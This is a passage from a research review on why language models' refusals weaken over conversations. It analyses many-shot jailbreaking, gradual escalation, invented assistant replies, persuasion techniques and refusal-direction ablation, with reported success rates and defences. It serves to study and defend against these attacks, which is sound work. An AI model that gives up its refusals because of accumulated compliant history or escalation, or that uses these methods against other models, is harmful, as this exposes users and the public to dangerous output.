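| 15 | 97% | 1.4% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 51% |
| 225 | over 99.9% | 97% |

In the middle column, every example has the same likelihood ratio, yet the probability rises from 3% to 97% between the fifth and fifteenth examples. So equal evidence at every turn can produce a rising risk, which an echo of constant strength can do only if its effects add up.

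The right-hand column is closer to how models behave. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, used the formula

log odds of C = b + γN^(1−α)

where b is the log of the prior odds, N is the number of examples, γ sets how much they count and α sets how quickly later ones lose force. The column uses an invented α of 0.5, with the first example still doubling the odds. The halfway point then moves from 10 examples to about 100. A tester who stopped at 15 would see a probability of about 1% and might wrongly conclude that examples hardly matter.

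Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 yes-or-no exchanges in which the assistant answered as a character, such as a psychopath or a narcissist, would. In some runs they also pushed the model's internal activity towards or away from that character, which had the same effect as changing the prior odds. Across five characters, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities in runs they had not used to fit it. The formula also predicted well how many examples it would take for the character to take over. However, they fitted it to averages over many inputs, and answering "yes" to a psychopath's statement is much less harmful than explaining how to make a weapon.

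The likelihood ratio depends heavily on the request. Both assistants would give a user a bread recipe, so that exchange has a ratio of about 1, and even a thousand recipes should leave the odds unchanged. Granting a blatantly dangerous request should have a ratio far above 2, and a refusal should have a ratio below 1.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) filled models' inputs with invented exchanges in which an assistant complied with harmful requests, then added a new request. On Claude 2.0, the attack never worked with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256. About 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B give malevolent answers to questions about their personality. These models are now several generations old.

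The improvement followed a power law:

−E[ log P(harmful reply | n examples) ] = C n^(−α) + K

The left side is the average negative log probability of a harmful reply, so it falls as the reply becomes more likely. (C here is a constant, not the complying assistant.) With invented values of C = 7, α = 0.5 and K = 0, and treating the average as the negative log of a single probability, the reply's probability is about 0.1% after one example, 17% after 16 and 65% after 256. Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve when models learned harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions, from examples. This suggests that many-shot jailbreaking is ordinary in-context learning with harmful content.

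Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from the examples (α was larger), as in-context learning predicts.

Examples about discrimination alone didn't make Claude 2.0 comply with requests about deception, but examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples about deception. This makes sense if the model is inferring a character, because a varied set of examples fits an assistant that will help with anything, while a narrow set also fits one that complies with only one kind of harmful request. Repetition of compliant openings such as "Sure" explains the result less well, since the narrow set would contain those too. The varied set might still have shared more vocabulary with the deception requests, so the experiment doesn't fully rule out an effect of wording.

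Anil and colleagues also translated the dialogues into another language, swapped the labels for user and assistant, and replaced the labels with "Question" and "Answer". These changes altered the starting point of the curve but not its slope, and if anything made the attack more effective. Translation is a limited test of whether wording matters, because if the final question was also in the new language, it could still share words with the examples.

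### Whether safety training changes the prior or the learning

Safety training could protect a model by lowering the prior odds of compliance or by making examples of compliance less persuasive. If training lowers the prior odds from 1 in a thousand to 1 in a million, and each example still doubles them, the model becomes as likely to comply as to refuse after about 20 examples instead of about 10. If training instead reduces the likelihood ratio to 1, each example leaves the odds unchanged, so adding more examples doesn't make compliance more likely.

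Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training, whether fine-tuning on example replies or reinforcement learning, raised the starting point C but left α about the same. Training on many-shot attacks that ended with harmless replies had the same effect. In the invented case above, doubling C would mean that an attacker needed four times as many examples, which is useful protection only if the input can't hold that many.

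Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, studied the question in small models that they trained from scratch on artificial text. Five random processes had generated the text, so they knew exactly what there was to learn. They then trained the models further on text from only one process, which suppressed the other four, and tested whether examples could bring a suppressed process back. For two hypotheses, their formula is

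P(next example | n examples) = (ρ₁p₁^(Kn+1) + ρ₂p₂^(Kn+1)) / (ρ₁p₁^(Kn) + ρ₂p₂^(Kn))

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the prior probabilities of the hypotheses, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of such an example under each, and K is how much the model learns per example. Suppression could change either the priors or what the model knows about each process.

A modest amount of further training changed the priors sharply but mostly left the knowledge in place, so examples could bring the suppressed behaviour back. More training weakened the knowledge too, though larger models needed more training before this happened. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one output over another, disrupted the model's knowledge more widely, including its knowledge of the process it was being trained to favour.

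Arora and colleagues then compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta trained it to follow instructions. The trained version was less likely to behave harmfully at first, but harmful behaviour still became dominant after enough examples. They concluded that the training had not made harmful behaviour harder to learn from examples.

That conclusion relies on the Bayesian formula to separate the prior from the learning, and other formulas fit the data just as well. Across seven real models, the formula's average error was 0.163, compared with 0.160 for a logistic curve with no theory behind it. Arora and colleagues say they haven't proved that language models are Bayesian learners. The formula did best on the artificial text, where it was better than the alternatives at predicting the rest of a learning curve from its first 5%.

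Training can also change in-context learning. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) reproduced the power law on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and then tested two defences. One removed the real markers of who is speaking from the user's message, so an attacker had to use imitations. The other trained the model further on about 4,000 conversations, including attacks that ended in a proper refusal or a polite reply. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the reply inappropriate in the longest attacks, which held up to 48 examples.

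| Behaviour in the examples | No defence | Markers removed | Further training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests, set 1 | 44% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Answering harmful requests, set 2 | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Answering harmful requests, set 3 | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Insulting the user | 96% | 73% | 0% | 1% |

The further training reduced the slope of the curve, in some cases to zero, even for sets 2 and 3, which were not in the training data. Ackerman and Panickssery think their training worked better than Anil and colleagues' because it included attacks with imitation markers. The retrained model could still learn a new task from examples, and it refused fewer harmless requests than before. It got slightly worse at ordinary conversation, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the original model's replies 53% of the time and the retrained model's 22%.

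Before any defence, the insulting replies also show how quickly examples lose force. The model insulted users in 2% of tests with no examples, 42% with four and 96% with 48. The first four examples therefore multiplied the odds by about 35, and the next 44 multiplied them by only about 33. (There were 100 tests at each length, so the 2% is just two replies.)

It is too early to treat the problem as solved. Ackerman and Panickssery tested one small model on inputs of at most 8,192 tokens, and they suspect that removing the markers worked partly because the model was too weak to make sense of the imitations. Removing markers also can't help when the assistant really did comply earlier in the conversation, because those replies have genuine markers. Meta had already reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks, so how well this kind of training works evidently depends on how it is done.

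A warning may be an easier defence. When Anil and colleagues placed cautionary text before and after a 205-example attack, its success rate fell from 61% to 2%. Adding examples of refusals instead lowered the rate only to 54%, a small effect in the direction the Bayesian account predicts.

### Whether length does the work

Kim and colleagues pose the biggest challenge to the in-context learning explanation. If harmless exchanges and meaningless filler weaken refusals as much as examples of compliance do, the model can't be learning compliance from the examples. A question about Italy's legal system, one of their harmless examples, should have a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it should barely shift the model toward compliance.

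Their results for the longest inputs are less favourable to this argument than the averages suggest. The table shows attack success rates with 512 exchanges, or about 128,000 tokens, after an instruction urging the model to drop its rules.

| Model | Harmful examples | Half harmful, half harmless | Harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85% | 68% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87% | 50% | 71% |
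| Qwen2.5-14B | 14% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4% | 13% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 0% | 2% |

Harmful examples were the most effective in the three models with the highest rates for them, and by a wide margin in Llama-3.1-70B. But harmless examples also had a clear effect, particularly in Qwen2.5-7B.

In shorter inputs the order was often reversed. A single harmless exchange raised Llama-3.1-70B's rate from 3% to 83%, while a single harmful one raised it to 47%. One exchange is about 250 tokens, so length can't be the reason. The reason may be that the exchange came right after an instruction to drop all rules. An assistant that answers normally instead of objecting has apparently accepted the instruction, so even a harmless answer could be evidence that the assistant is complying.

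The same model's rate then fell as the input grew. With harmful examples, it was 5% or less at every length from 16 to 256 exchanges, then rose to 85% at 512. In-context learning doesn't predict the initial fall. Dilution may explain it, since a long input could weaken an instruction to misbehave as well as an instruction to be safe.

The jump at the longest inputs may have more to do with models working badly near their input limit than with either explanation. Arora and colleagues found that many models deteriorate near the end of the text they can process, so they discarded the last 10%. Kim and colleagues' longest inputs fall in that region. With a plain instruction to be helpful, harmful examples succeeded at most 10% of the time in all six models up to about 64,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the rate reached 92% in Qwen2.5-7B and 78% in Llama-3.1-70B, but stayed at zero in the two smaller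 Llama models.

Kim and colleagues have better evidence for length in a comparison that held the size of the input fixed. Llama-3.1-70B complied in 88% of tests when 128 long harmful examples filled it, 85% with 512 medium ones and 80% with 2,048 short ones. If every example counted equally, sixteen times as many should have had a much larger effect. (The longer examples contain more evidence each, and rates this high leave little room to rise, so this isn't conclusive either.)

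Two of their other results support in-context learning. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, was more vulnerable to harmful examples and resisted harmless ones. In Gemini 1.5 Pro, 512 different harmful examples raised the rate from 14% to 31%, while repeating a few harmless examples to the same length lowered it from 13% to 3%. Repeating a few harmful examples lowered it to under 1%, which agrees with Anil and colleagues' finding that variety matters.

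The studies also found different levels of vulnerability in Llama-3.1-8B. Ackerman and Panickssery got harmful answers in up to 44% of tests with 48 examples, while Kim and colleagues got none with 512. The format may explain the difference. Kim and colleagues labelled the turns "User:" and "Assistant:". If those labels were plain text, their test resembled Ackerman and Panickssery's test without the genuine markers, which also produced almost no harmful answers. Another possible reason is that Kim and colleagues kept only questions that their test models refused at the start.

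Under the power law, the log probability of harmful replies can rise smoothly for a long time without the model ever complying. In Llama-3.1-8B, these replies became steadily more probable as examples accumulated, but the success rate stayed close to zero.

Length seems to matter most near the limit of what a model can process, and the content of the examples matters at much shorter lengths. Twenty messages of ordinary length come to a few thousand tokens, far below a current model's limit, so Kim and colleagues' results at 128,000 tokens do little to explain why refusals might loosen in a conversation that short.

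### When the model writes its own examples

In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker writes the assistant's earlier replies, all of which comply. In an ordinary conversation the model writes them itself, and some may be refusals. This difference matters because an ideal Bayesian predictor that learns only from its own replies would not drift towards compliance on average.

Suppose the probability of C, the complying assistant, is 10%. The user makes a mildly doubtful request, which C would grant 80% of the time and R would grant 40% of the time. The chance of a yes is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 44%. A yes raises the probability of C to 0.08/0.44, or about 18.2%, and a no lowers it to 0.02/0.56, or about 3.6%. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by how often each answer happens, is 0.44 × 18.2% + 0.56 × 3.6%, or the original 10%.

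The same calculation applies at every later turn. Individual conversations diverge, because early compliance makes later compliance more likely and an early refusal makes later refusals more likely, but the average compliance rate stays the same. A rise in the average must therefore have another cause. The user's messages might raise it, if reckless requests and reckless replies tend to occur together in the text that models learn from. It could also rise if software favours the likeliest reply, or if the user discards refusals and continues from compliant replies. Real models are also not ideal predictors, so their prediction errors could change the average too.

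This makes in-context learning a weaker explanation for ordinary conversations than the success of many-shot jailbreaking might suggest. It also means researchers need to count every conversation they start. If they only examine those that ended in compliance, they will find a history of earlier compliance even if the average never changed.

### Whether priming is a rival explanation

Implicit-learning theories of human priming also treat it as learning from recent input, so priming and in-context learning may be the same thing under two names. Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024), in *Is In-context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, tested this with the inverse frequency effect, the stronger priming that follows an unexpected sentence form. Language models showed the effect, and the researchers concluded that in-context learning can be seen as learning from errors. (The evidence for the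 effect in people is mixed.)

Bayes' rule gives a similar result for refusals. If an assistant grants a request that a refusing assistant would almost never grant, the likelihood ratio is large, and the odds shift heavily toward the assistant being a compliant one. One surprising act of compliance should therefore loosen later refusals more than several expected acts would.

In a later paper, *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, the same researchers (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) recorded Llama-2-13B's internal activity after it had read several sentences of one form, such as "gave the ball to the child". They averaged these recordings and added the result to the model's activity while it processed a different sentence with no preceding text. This reproduced priming for all 22 verbs they tested when the activity came from layer 15 or later of the model's 40 layers. Other researchers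 have used the same method to make models perform tasks the models had learned from examples, so priming and in-context learning appear to share at least part of their mechanism.

However, the added activity did not reproduce the inverse frequency effect. Unexpected forms had less influence than expected ones, the reverse of what happens when the model reads the sentences itself. Zhou and colleagues compare the part they captured to the short-lived activation in theories of human priming, and the missing part to implicit learning. They recorded activity at only one position in the sentence, so the missing part may have been elsewhere.

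Another experiment suggests caution about equating learning in models with learning in people. *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025) had people and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, judge sentences in an artificial language. People quickly learned the word order, and those who frequently saw the patterns gradually got better at the harder rule about which words went together. The models did not improve over time, and o3-mini rejected nearly every sentence. But asking a model whether sentences are grammatical is a poor way to find out what it has learned implicitly, and both models are now old.

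It seems reasonable to treat priming in language models as one kind of in-context learning, as Jumelet and colleagues do. The remaining disagreement is about whether the model picks up a way of wording things or a way of responding to requests.

Even a shared word could be evidence about the assistant. If each shared name raised the odds of compliance by 10%, as in the earlier invented example, about seven names would raise them as much as one act of compliance that doubled the odds. In that case, shared wording could contribute to safety drift but still be a minor cause.

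### Predictions that still differ

Entrainment and in-context learning differ most clearly in how much they depend on surface wording, and paraphrasing the model's earlier compliant replies would test this. Anil and colleagues' results with varied topics suggest that most of the effect would survive paraphrasing, but they changed the topics of the examples as well as the wording. Repeated wording clearly strengthens grammatical priming in models, but nobody has shown that it matters as much for refusals.

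The trend with model size is harder to interpret. The Claude 2.0 result fits in-context learning, but some kinds of copying also get stronger with size. Using a plain instruction and 512 harmful examples, Kim and colleagues found opposite trends in the two model families they tested. The success rate rose from 0% to 78% between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, and fell from 92% to 4% between the smallest and largest of the three Qwen models.

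Because safety training often differs between model sizes, a better test would hold it constant and give models of each size the same history of compliance, once in its original wording and once paraphrased. If models learn a way of responding in context, the paraphrase should loosen refusals more as models grow, whereas if they mainly copy wording, it should be much less effective than the original at every size.

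## Multi-turn jailbreak studies with control conditions

Most studies of multi-turn jailbreaks measure how often an attack works, which doesn't explain why it works. A few compare conversations that differ in only one or two respects, such as whether the requests escalate or whether the model has already refused. None of them isolates the effect of shared wording, but several test other explanations for why refusals loosen.

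### Repeating a request or working up to it

Li and colleagues put the same 100 harmful requests to four models in three ways. They asked once, asked up to ten times in one conversation with slight rephrasing after refusals, or began with safe, related topics and moved gradually towards the request within ten turns. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and a score of at least 4 at any turn counted as a success.

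| Model | Asked once | Repeated | Gradual escalation | Ten independent tries (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% | over 99% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% | 72% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% | 40% |

The last column is an estimate that applies the earlier formula for repeated tries to the rate for asking once, assuming that every try at every request has the same chance of success. For three of the four models, this estimate is within four percentage points of the rate for gradual escalation. But when Li and colleagues repeated the requests, success rose by only two to six points, so the close match doesn't show that escalation works merely by allowing ten tries. In Cisco's tests, GPT-5.4's rate in conversation also matched the rate expected from ten independent tries, but that match now seems much weaker evidence that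 the number of attempts explains the rate.

Repetition may achieve so little because requests differ in how likely the model is to grant them. GPT-4o's figures are about what one would expect if it always granted 11 of the 100 requests and had less than a 1% chance per try of granting each of the others. Another possible reason is that each failed try leaves a refusal in the transcript, which should make later refusals more likely through both in-context learning and entrainment. Making each request in ten fresh conversations would distinguish these explanations, but Li and colleagues didn't include that condition.

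The refusals also make the result on escalation harder to interpret. Li and colleagues use repetition as a control for length, and conclude that organising a conversation towards a harmful aim helps more than repeating the request. But a conversation of repeated requests consists largely of refusals, while an escalating one gives the assistant many chances to help. In-context learning from earlier compliance would therefore produce the same gap. Refusals also tend to be short, so the repeated conversations may have contained less text despite having a similar number of turns.

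### Rising, mild and shuffled questions

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues asked seven models a series of preliminary questions before each of 50 harmful ones. The preliminary questions became steadily more malicious, stayed mild, or varied in no consistent order. All three conditions had the same number of turns.

| Model | Rising | Constantly mild | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
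| Vicuna-13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

Rising sequences were the best or joint best on every model, and Li and colleagues take this as further support for organisation over accumulation. However, constantly mild sequences came within 10 points of rising ones on five of the seven models. With 50 target questions, 10 points is a difference of five questions. Only Llama-3 and Gemma show a large advantage for escalation. (Li and colleagues single out ChatGLM along with Llama-3, but ChatGLM's gap is only 8 points.)

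The average harmfulness scores offer weak support for an effect of escalation. Mistral's replies averaged 4.64 out of 5 after escalating questions and 3.88 after mild ones, so escalation led to more harmful replies even though the success rates were similar. For the two Vicuna models, both the success rates and the average scores were identical in the two conditions, which is surprising if chance affects the replies.

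Mild questions had a large effect even on Llama-3. Li and colleagues' figures for the gain over each conversation imply that the jailbreak success rate began at or near zero, so it rose to 46% with mild questions and 82% with escalating ones. Mild questions therefore produced more than half the increase that escalating ones did.

Li and colleagues' result doesn't show that conversation length was responsible, because the earlier questions were mild but not harmless. A model that has answered several slightly doubtful requests has a history of complying with them, and given in-context learning, we would expect that history to affect its later answers. To separate length from compliance, they would have needed an equally long series of harmless questions.

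Length can't explain the Vicuna models' results, since shuffling cut their rates by more than 70 points without changing the number of turns. A very malicious question near the start may have drawn a refusal, which then made later refusals more likely. Shuffling barely affected Mistral and Qwen2, which fits this explanation if they seldom refused anything. This explanation is a guess, because the published rates don't show how often the models refused the preliminary questions.

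Priming predicts that the most recent wording should have the most influence. A rising sequence ends with language close to that of the harmful request, whereas a mild one doesn't, so rising sequences should have a clear advantage. They had a clear advantage on two models. On the others there was often little room for improvement, since mild questions already succeeded at least 90% of the time on four of them.

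### How much comes from searching

Zhang and colleagues tested how much extra attempts help jailbreak attacks. They ran five attack methods on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two Llama 3 models, first with up to 50 exchanges per request, then with at most 10 and no restarts. Under the tighter limit, the success rates of three methods fell by 12 to 36 percentage points. The other two methods, which rely on gradual escalation, changed much less, from a fall of 7.5 points to a rise of 5. Extra attempts therefore help a lot when the attacker keeps abandoning conversations and restarting, but much less when the attacker escalates within one conversation. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that repetition alone achieves little.

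They also compared two ways of running complete attacks several times. One used a different planned strategy for each run, and the other kept the same strategy and relied on random variation in the messages. Both eventually reached similar success rates. Every run starts with an empty transcript, so the model can't drift from one run to the next, and the rise in success across runs must come from having more tries.

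Zhang and colleagues then swapped components between attacks. The component that writes the messages had the largest effect, while the rules for revising a failed message or deciding whether to retry had moderate effects. In the two strongest methods, the attacker writes each message after seeing the model's earlier replies. Li and colleagues similarly found, with turns and retries held constant, that success rose from 77% to 98% on DeepSeek-V3 and from 27% to 47% on Gemini 3.1 Flash when the attacker adapted its plan instead of following a fixed one. When the attacker adapts during a conversation, a rising success rate may mean that the attacker is improving, as happened in the benchmark whose defending model kept no memory between rounds.

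An attacker who responds to the model's replies will probably use more of its vocabulary, so these attacks may produce more convergence, but neither study measured convergence. A message could also succeed simply because it answers the model's last objection.

The results on model size fit in-context learning somewhat better than they fit dilution. In tests with 10 exchanges, where all three judges had to agree that an attack had succeeded, four of the five methods succeeded more often on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 than on the 8-billion one. The strongest method's success rate was 63.5% on the larger model and 45.9% on the smaller one. Larger models learn better from examples, but they also write more competent answers, which could help harmful replies satisfy all three judges. Newer models don't necessarily follow this trend. The same method succeeded on 67.3% of requests with GPT-4o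 but only 18.3% with GPT-5.

Scoring could also explain some of the gap between 18% and 71% in Li and colleagues' first experiment. Zhang and colleagues tested the same kind of escalation on GPT-4o and found a success rate of 86.8% with the method's original judge, but only 17.6% when all three judges had to agree. Li and colleagues used a different judge, so their 71% wouldn't necessarily fall as far. But a lenient judge might inflate the result for escalation more than the result for repeating a request. Escalation produces long replies on subjects close to the harmful request, which are easy to mistake for success, while repetition mostly produces refusals.

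### Long inputs and long conversations

Studies of ten-turn conversations can't rule out an effect at much greater lengths, and Kim and colleagues found such an effect near their models' context limit. By contrast, in more recent tests, single inputs of up to 843,000 tokens reportedly caused no loss of safety in Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Neither did 300 turns of neutral conversation, totalling about 210,000 tokens. But 300 turns of persuasion, totalling only 44,000 tokens, completely wore down the models' safe behaviour.

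If length were the main cause, the neutral conversation should have weakened refusals more, because it was nearly five times as long. The testers also mixed persuasive messages randomly among neutral ones. The models kept refusing even when 75% of the messages were persuasive, and complied only when the persuasion formed a continuous story. This is hard to explain by the number of persuasive messages alone. In-context learning explains it more easily if the neutral exchanges, in which the assistant behaved normally, served as examples of normal behaviour.

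These tests were small, with about 90 calls for the long single inputs, so they could have missed an effect of a percentage point or two. They also covered attempts to extract data that the models had instructions to protect, which may not work like requests for dangerous information. Still, dilution alone seems unlikely to explain why a 44,000-token conversation succeeded where an 843,000-token input failed.

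### Earlier agreements and earlier refusals

Persuasion experiments offer a more direct test of whether agreeing to one thing makes a model more likely to agree to another. In 126,000 conversations, Meincke and colleagues tested whether seven persuasion techniques known from research on people would get models to grant objectionable requests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports that models complied 51.3% of the time on average with the techniques and 35.3% without them. The strongest technique was commitment, in which the model first agrees to something smaller, much like the foot-in-the-door effect in people.

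In-context learning predicts this result, since the small agreement is an example of compliance. The result doesn't rule out priming, because a small request that leads up to a larger one will usually share some of its vocabulary. The average gain of 16 points is much smaller than the gains from gradual escalation in Li and colleagues' experiment, though the models, requests and scoring were different.

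If agreement carries over, refusal might too. Jordan cites a 2025 study by Singhania and colleagues in which the success rate of attacks fell from 54.7% to 6.6% in conversations that began with a refusal. Much of that difference could arise because the model immediately refuses the most dangerous requests and would have kept refusing them anyway. Wei and colleagues provided better causal evidence in 2023, when they inserted examples of refusals into the input and attacks succeeded less often. But adding refusals did little to stop Anil and colleagues' many-shot attack.

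Jordan tested the effect of a refusal directly, on nine models. The 60 test requests asked the model to name one institution that, in its opinion, fitted an accusation. Each had a larger version, which asked the model to rank every institution of that kind, declare the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed. Jordan made each test request either at the start of a new conversation, after a harmless factual question on the same subject, or after the larger version, which was written to be refused. Jordan ran each test ten times and counted a reply as compliant only if two judge models agreed.

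| Model | New conversation | After a harmless question | After the larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
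| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |

Four Claude models were more willing to grant the smaller request after the larger one than in a new conversation. Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro were less willing, and the other two models showed no clear change. The contents of the transcripts alone can't explain why similar transcripts push models in opposite directions, so differences in training must matter too.

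Answering a harmless question first made all nine models less compliant than in a new conversation, by 17.8 points on average. Compared with that baseline, the larger request made every model more compliant, by 1 point for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 55 points for Opus 5. Jordan prefers to compare with a new conversation, which makes sense for judging whether the technique works better than asking directly. But safety drift concerns conversations that already have a history, so the comparison with a harmless question matters too. The drop after a harmless question is also further evidence against the idea that any extra text weakens refusals, although one exchange adds very little text.

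Jordan also tried the smaller request after a refusal on an unrelated subject. All nine models complied less often than after the related refusal, so retreating to a smaller version of the same request seems to help on every model. Jordan thinks that models try to be consistent with their previous reply, and that the outcome depends on how much the refusal covered. A model that objected to the insults can name an institution without contradicting itself, but if it said that it doesn't judge institutions at all, the same refusal covers the smaller request.

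Jordan's experiment therefore doesn't fully test whether refusing a request makes a model more likely to refuse the same request again. The smaller request is less objectionable, and it asks for an opinion about institutions, which is very different from asking for help with a weapon. In a separate test using requests that six of the models sometimes refused on public benchmarks, none became significantly more compliant after refusing a larger version, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points.

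Jordan attributes the difference to the kind of output requested. Most of the benchmark requests were for something usable, such as instructions or code. When 265 refused requests of this kind were reworded to ask for an explanation of the same topic, 263 were no longer refused. A conversation that moves from instructions to explanations can therefore look like safety drift even though the model would have given the explanation at the start.

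### Whether it matters who said the words

Some jailbreak papers, including *Response Attack* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2025), name psychological priming as the mechanism behind their attacks. Much of the human research they cite concerns passing cues, such as shop music and company logos, and has little to do with how two speakers settle on a name for something.

Miao and colleagues added an invented assistant reply to the conversation, which was effective. Both priming and in-context learning predict this result, so the study's comparisons are more useful than its analogy to priming. Leaving out the user's opening message lowered the average success rate across eight models only from 78.7% to 75.6%. In a separate comparison, removing the assistant's text lowered it to 48.5%, but that change also removed the user's final message. The assistant's earlier words therefore seem to matter more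 than the user's, though how much more is uncertain.

Which speaker appears to have said the earlier words may matter less. The jailbreak success rate remained at 74.8% when the input no longer showed who had said what. Priming easily explains this result, since a word can prime a model regardless of who used it. In-context learning explains it less easily because it depends on the assistant having complied, though a model can often guess from the text which speaker was the assistant. However, Ackerman and Panickssery successfully defended a model by removing genuine speaker markers, which suggests that the apparent speaker does matter.

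Tests that use invented replies probably overstate the influence of a model's real replies, because an invented reply can contain something the model would have refused to write. A fairer test would compare the model's own replies with equally harmful replies from another model. If authorship matters, the model's own replies should have the larger effect.

Ha, Kim and colleagues found in *One-Shot is Enough* (2025) that compressing a multi-turn jailbreak into a single message can preserve its effect and sometimes increase it. Part of the increase may come from extra tries, since their headline comparison set the best of several compressed versions against one original conversation. A single message contains no earlier replies from the model, so these attacks worked without any history of compliance or any convergence between the two sides on a description. Neither is therefore necessary for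 an attack that began as a conversation. The compressed versions were also less than half as long on average, so length can't explain their success.

The user's wording could still have primed the model, and spreading a harmful aim over several questions could still have hidden it. In a real conversation, earlier compliance and shared terms might make an attack more likely to succeed, even if it can succeed without them. Compressing a conversation prevents the attacker from adapting to the model's replies, as attackers did in the two strongest methods that Zhang and colleagues tested.

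## Hidden-state studies of harm and refusal across turns

A model that grants a dangerous request late in a conversation may have stopped treating the request as harmful, or may still treat it as harmful but fail to refuse. The transcript looks the same either way, so researchers have tried to tell the two apart by examining hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network computes for each token of input and output.

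### Harmfulness and refusal as directions

In Llama-3-8B, the hidden state at each token and layer consists of 4,096 numbers, which mean little individually. Researchers therefore average the states over many harmful requests, average them again over many harmless ones, and subtract:

v = average state for harmful requests − average state for harmless requests

They call v a direction and score a new state by how far it lies along v. Suppose a state had only two numbers, with averages of (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. Then v is (4, 0), so only the first number affects the score, and a new state of (4, 7) lies three-quarters of the way from the harmless average to the harmful one.

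Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed such a direction in 13 open chat models, using the hidden states just after the end of the user's request. Removing the direction from the models' internal activity made them refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, including a question about the benefits of yoga. The direction therefore influences a model's behavior as well as predicting it. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, later found that different kinds of refusal have different directions, although pushing a model along any of them changes how often it refuses in nearly the same way.

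Models usually refuse harmful requests, so a direction computed like this could represent the harm, the refusal or both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by measuring hidden states at two positions. They explain in a forum post of the same name that states at the last token of the user's request cluster by whether the request is harmful, while states a few tokens later, after the markers that close the user's turn, cluster by whether the model will refuse.

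To check that the two directions do different things, Zhao and colleagues followed each harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm. Pushing the model along the harmfulness direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing it along the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No". The first result is more convincing, because the refusal direction itself promotes words like "No". They also found that some single-prompt jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact, so a model can comply with a request that it still represents as harmful.

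### The same reply after more of the conversation

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) studied how a model represents its own reply. They took the final, harmful reply from a successful jailbreak and fed it back to the model after different amounts of the preceding conversation. The reply's wording stayed the same, so any change in its hidden states had to come from the context.

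Bullwinkel and colleagues scored the model's hidden states with a small classifier, trained on 4,800 single exchanges to distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones. It was more than 99% accurate on held-out single exchanges. As they included more of the preceding conversation, the classifier generally labelled fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful. When they replaced the conversation with a blunt version of the request, it labelled many more as harmful. They suggest that each message in a gradual escalation keeps the model in a "benign" region of its internal space, where nothing triggers a refusal.

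This evidence comes from five conversations, all using the same style of escalation, and two versions of one 8-billion-parameter model. One version had extra training against jailbreaks, which had cut the success rate of unfamiliar single-prompt attacks to 3.8% but still let through about half of the escalating ones. All five attacks succeeded, so there were no failed attacks for comparison. The classifier's training data also included no conversations, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may have responded to some other difference between conversations and single exchanges.

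Restoring just one earlier exchange, the one immediately before the final message, usually produced the largest drop, which doesn't look much like slow accumulation. This mildly supports the entrainment explanation, since priming favours recent wording. But by then in an escalation, the previous reply may already be close to the forbidden content, which would also make it a strong example of compliance.

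### Harm in the user's messages

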